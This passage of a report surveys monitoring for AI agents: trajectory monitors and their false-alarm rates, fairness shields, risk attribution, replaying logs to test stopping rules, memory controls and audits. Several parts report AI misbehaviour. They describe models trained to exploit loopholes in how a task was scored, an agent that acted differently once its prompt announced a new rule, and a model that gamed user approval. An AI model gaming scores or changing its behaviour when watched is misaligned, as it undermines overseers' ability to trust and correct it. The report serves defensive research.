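| Keyword check on each action | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each action alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model shown the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Tracked risk level and type of task | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The monitor warned of violations an average of 3.7 steps ahead, but the type of task, rather than any benefit from tracking sequences, may explain all of its success. Every communication run in the study contained a violation, as did 80% of the data-handling runs, compared with 3% or 4% of the rest. The test set had the same mix, so it should have contained about 20 communication runs and 20 data-handling runs. A rule that flagged all 40 without looking at any actions would have caught 36 of the 38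 violations and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs, matching the monitor's detection rate of 94.7% and false-alarm rate of 11.8%.

The definition of a violation also favours the monitor, because the monitor uses rules similar to those used to label the runs. The rules cannot take the text of the emails into account, so a summary with all personal details properly removed may count as a leak. A fairer test would give every monitor the type of task, have people label the violations, and include many communication runs that end safely.

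*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares the two approaches on written reasoning. Monitors missed 42.2% of the flawed arguments when they judged each step before seeing the conclusion, and 38.3% when they read the whole text. The reported accuracy implies that they wrongly flagged about 35% of the sound arguments when judging step by step and about 34% when reading the whole text. These figures are averages, and individual models differed widely. Judging step by step, Fable 5 wrongly flagged only about 3% of sound arguments, while a small DeepSeek model flagged 82%.

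False alarms build up in a step-by-step check for the same reason that harm does. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps will flag about a third of harmless 20-step trajectories, if its mistakes are independent. But a judge that waits for the whole trajectory cannot stop an email the agent has already sent. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cautions that its comparison of the two approaches does not isolate the effect of waiting, since the step-by-step judges also had less information and made more separate decisions.

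A monitor that reads an agent's whole trajectory can still misjudge it. Early safety models such as Llama Guard judged a single prompt or response, and developers have since built others for complete agent trajectories, according to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026). *DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even leading models had an F1 score of only 76.7% at telling safe trajectories from unsafe ones. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Checking only the end result is even worse. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites tests in which such checks passed agents that had broken the required procedure or returned nothing.

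Monitoring may work better when each step is judged alongside a short summary of what came before. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained models to exploit loopholes in how a task was scored, then put them in a text game with options such as choosing an easy grader. One monitor used only a signal of loophole-seeking from inside the model. A bad action followed about 52% of the fifth of steps it rated riskiest, no better than flagging steps at random. Adding the model's uncertainty, its previous action and its position in the task raised this figure to about 81%. The extra information did not help detect outright cheating, which was much rarer. The internal signal alone caught 68% of those actions, while the fuller monitor caught 60%.

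Several agents can also share one monitor. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) had a language model inspect 1,000 artificial messages, half of them attacks. It reached an F1 of 0.86 and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless messages, which implies that it caught about 84% of the attacks. A separate check for patterns across several messages detected behaviour that fixed rules missed, but it could not distinguish someone probing for information from someone repeating a question for a legitimate reason. The medical practice would have the same trouble with a patient who asks three times about one prescription.

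These rates would look much worse in normal use, where attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the monitor raises about 110 false alarms and 0.84 real ones per 1,000 messages, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Staff will soon stop reading them. The inspection also took several seconds per message on a laptop, compared with less than a millisecond for the fixed rules.

### Fairness monitors and shields

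A fairness monitor tracks a gap between groups, such as the difference in their loan approval rates, and raises an alarm when the evidence shows the gap is too wide. A fairness shield intervenes by changing some of the decisions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents shields that keep the gap within a limit by the end of a set number of decisions, while changing as little as possible.

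Suppose a lender will decide on five applicants from each of two groups, and the approval rates may differ by at most 20 percentage points. It has approved four of the five in group A and two of the first three in group B, so it must approve at least one of the last two in group B. The lending model would reject the next applicant. A shield, which can overrule the model, could approve the applicant at a cost of 1 unit in expected losses. If the shield allows this rejection, there is a 50% chance that the model will also reject the last applicant, and overruling it then would cost 3 units on average. Waiting has an expected cost of 1.5 units, so the shield approves the applicant now. The shield makes such choices by calculating backwards from the final decision. Similarly, the best check on an agent's budget accounts for the least harm still to come.

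The shield guarantees the limit for the chosen period, but fairness in each period does not guarantee fairness overall.

| Month | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| January | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| February | 1 of 10 | 10 of 100 |
| Total | 91 of 110 | 19 of 110 |

A lender can approve groups A and B at equal rates in each of two months, yet approve 83% of group A and 17% of group B over the two months combined, because more of group B applied in the month when the lender was strict. Cano Córdoba gives a counterexample to one simple way of extending a shield over repeated periods, and develops a dynamic version that takes the past into account.

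A shield needs data on each applicant's group, which EU law restricts, and a prediction of who will apply next. It can also treat individuals arbitrarily, since the same application may succeed or fail depending on its place in the queue. It controls only the measure it is given, so a shield that enforces equal approval rates could still lower a group's credit scores, as in Liu's lending model.

### Inferring where the risk comes from

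After an alarm, a developer still has to work out whether to fix the data, the model or the hardware. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that tries to infer this from behaviour. It predicts what the monitored system will do next and compares the prediction with what happens. If the difference is surprising, it adjusts its estimates of the hidden risk in the datasets, hardware and models. It treats these risks as slow to change, which helps to separate lasting faults from temporary ones. Each component has its own risk budget, and CENTRY can reduce the use of a component whose risk is too high.

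Different faults can look the same from outside. Suppose the medical assistant starts double-booking patients, and CENTRY had previously put the chance of a fault at 2% for the appointment data and 8% for the latest model. If either fault would produce double bookings equally often, the evidence raises both probabilities but leaves the model four times as likely as the data to be at fault. That ratio comes entirely from the initial guess. Records of past failures with known causes would help, and CENTRY can use them.

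Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not identify the source, and describe the split into three components as a first approximation. The split leaves out human oversight, outside tools and interactions with other AI systems, which are important routes for cumulative harm, although a developer could add them. The main budget rule applies to the total risk, so a model can exceed its own budget if the datasets and hardware stay far enough below theirs. They prove that CENTRY can keep risk within budget under stated assumptions and give an illustrative example, but neither is evidence that it would find the right fault in a deployed system.

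### Testing a change on past records

Developers often change an agent after an alarm, and then need to know whether the change will help. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine in *AGENT-RISK* how much developers can learn from existing logs before trying the change on users. For example, a developer might want to stop an agent whenever a second model gives one of the agent's actions a risk score above 0.94. If the scores in a logged episode were 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, this rule would have stopped the episode at the third action.

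A developer can test a new stopping rule by replaying logged episodes. If the rule would not have changed an episode, the logged result stands. If it would have stopped the agent, the developer can work out the result from a log that records when any harm occurred. If the log records only that harm occurred at some point, the developer cannot tell whether stopping would have prevented it. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the highest harm rate they could not rule out rose by up to 2.5 times when the logs lacked this timing.

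Logs don't record what the agent would have done if the new rule had blocked an action and let it try something else. For example, suppose 960 of 1,000 episodes have a known result under the new rule, with nine cases of harm, and the agent would try again in the other 40. The harm rate could be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the 40 does harm, to 4.9%, if all of them do. A developer with a limit of 2% can't tell from the log whether the rule meets it. But if the developer saved the state of the system at each point where the rule would block an action, it can rerun just those 40 episodes. If four of them do harm, the estimate is 1.3%.

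Zhao and colleagues tested two such rules on a coding agent. A log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to approve or reject either one. Rerunning only the blocked episodes led to the same decisions as a live trial, with half as many calls to the agent. Predictions from the reruns failed when the agent's prompt announced the new rule, because the agent then behaved differently from the start. They also failed when the researchers started from a clean workspace although the real agents shared one.

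### Controls on memory

Developers can monitor an agent more directly through its memory, because they can read and remove its notes. Stewart proposes letting users see and delete what an agent remembers. To support this, the developer would record where each memory came from and which conclusions the agent drew from it.

Suppose a patient mentions taking insulin. The assistant notes this, infers that the patient has diabetes and stores a preference for early appointments. If the patient deletes the first note, the software can use its record of sources to remove the other two. But the assistant may still have an old request for glucose test strips, from which it can infer the diabetes again. Stewart also wants to prevent this, which would require finding every combination of facts from which the assistant could infer the deleted one.

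It is also difficult to show that a note in an agent's memory affected a reply. A developer can generate the reply with and without the note, but language models often vary their wording even when nothing has changed, so a reliable comparison takes several attempts. This is more practical for a sample of requests than for all of them. Each month, a developer could repeat Al-Tawaha and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without memory to see whether an agent's notes were making it less safe, even if no single note looked dangerous.

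None of these controls applies to what a model has learned through retraining, because retraining spreads changes across the model's parameters. Stewart presents the controls as goals and does not test them.

### Late outcomes, privacy and access

Most of these methods can detect harm only as fast as information about it arrives. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a day and learns after 90 days whether a borrower has missed payments. If the rate of bad loans jumps from 1% to 3%, the lender will have made 9,000 loans at the new rate, about 270 of them bad, before it sees the first relevant result. The running score then needs only two or three more days on average to detect the change. Monitoring an early sign of trouble, such as a missed first payment, could bring detection forward by months, compared with a day or so for a better statistical test.

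*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) examines substitute measures for systems that make decisions about risk before the true outcomes are known. It distinguishes changes that reduce performance from harmless ones, which should not trigger an expensive response. A substitute can mislead, however, if the agent's behaviour changes what the measure indicates. For example, users' approval stopped being a reasonable sign of a good reply once OpenAI trained a model to earn it.

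Outcomes can also be missing, as they are for rejected borrowers and for patients who stop using the assistant. Collecting more of the same data will not fill these gaps. The practice could telephone a random sample of patients who have stopped writing, which costs more than reading a log but reaches patients whose outcomes are not in the log.

Linking a person's interactions over time creates a privacy problem, which is why Anthropic's researchers analysed each Claude conversation separately. Gosmar and Dahl suggest keeping anonymised logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. But if a company removes every identifier, it can no longer add up one patient's prescriptions, for example. It can instead replace names with permanent codes, although a long enough history may identify someone without a name. Storing only running totals exposes less information, but the company must know in advance which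 totals it will need.

Outside auditors usually have no access to logs. They can send test requests, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that common advice is to assemble 10 to 50 test cases. If a system does harm in 3% of cases, 50 random tests have a 22% chance of finding no harm. The paper's method lets auditors choose each test based on earlier results, so they can concentrate on areas where failures seem likely, and stop at any time, while still controlling the rate of false alarms.

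An auditor who opens a new account sees an agent with an empty memory, and may never see how it treats someone who has used it for a year. Building realistic histories in test accounts would help, but each one would take months of work. Regulators could instead require companies to share their running totals and evidence scores, but they would also need a random sample of the underlying records, because a company that fails to recognise harm will report a reassuring score.
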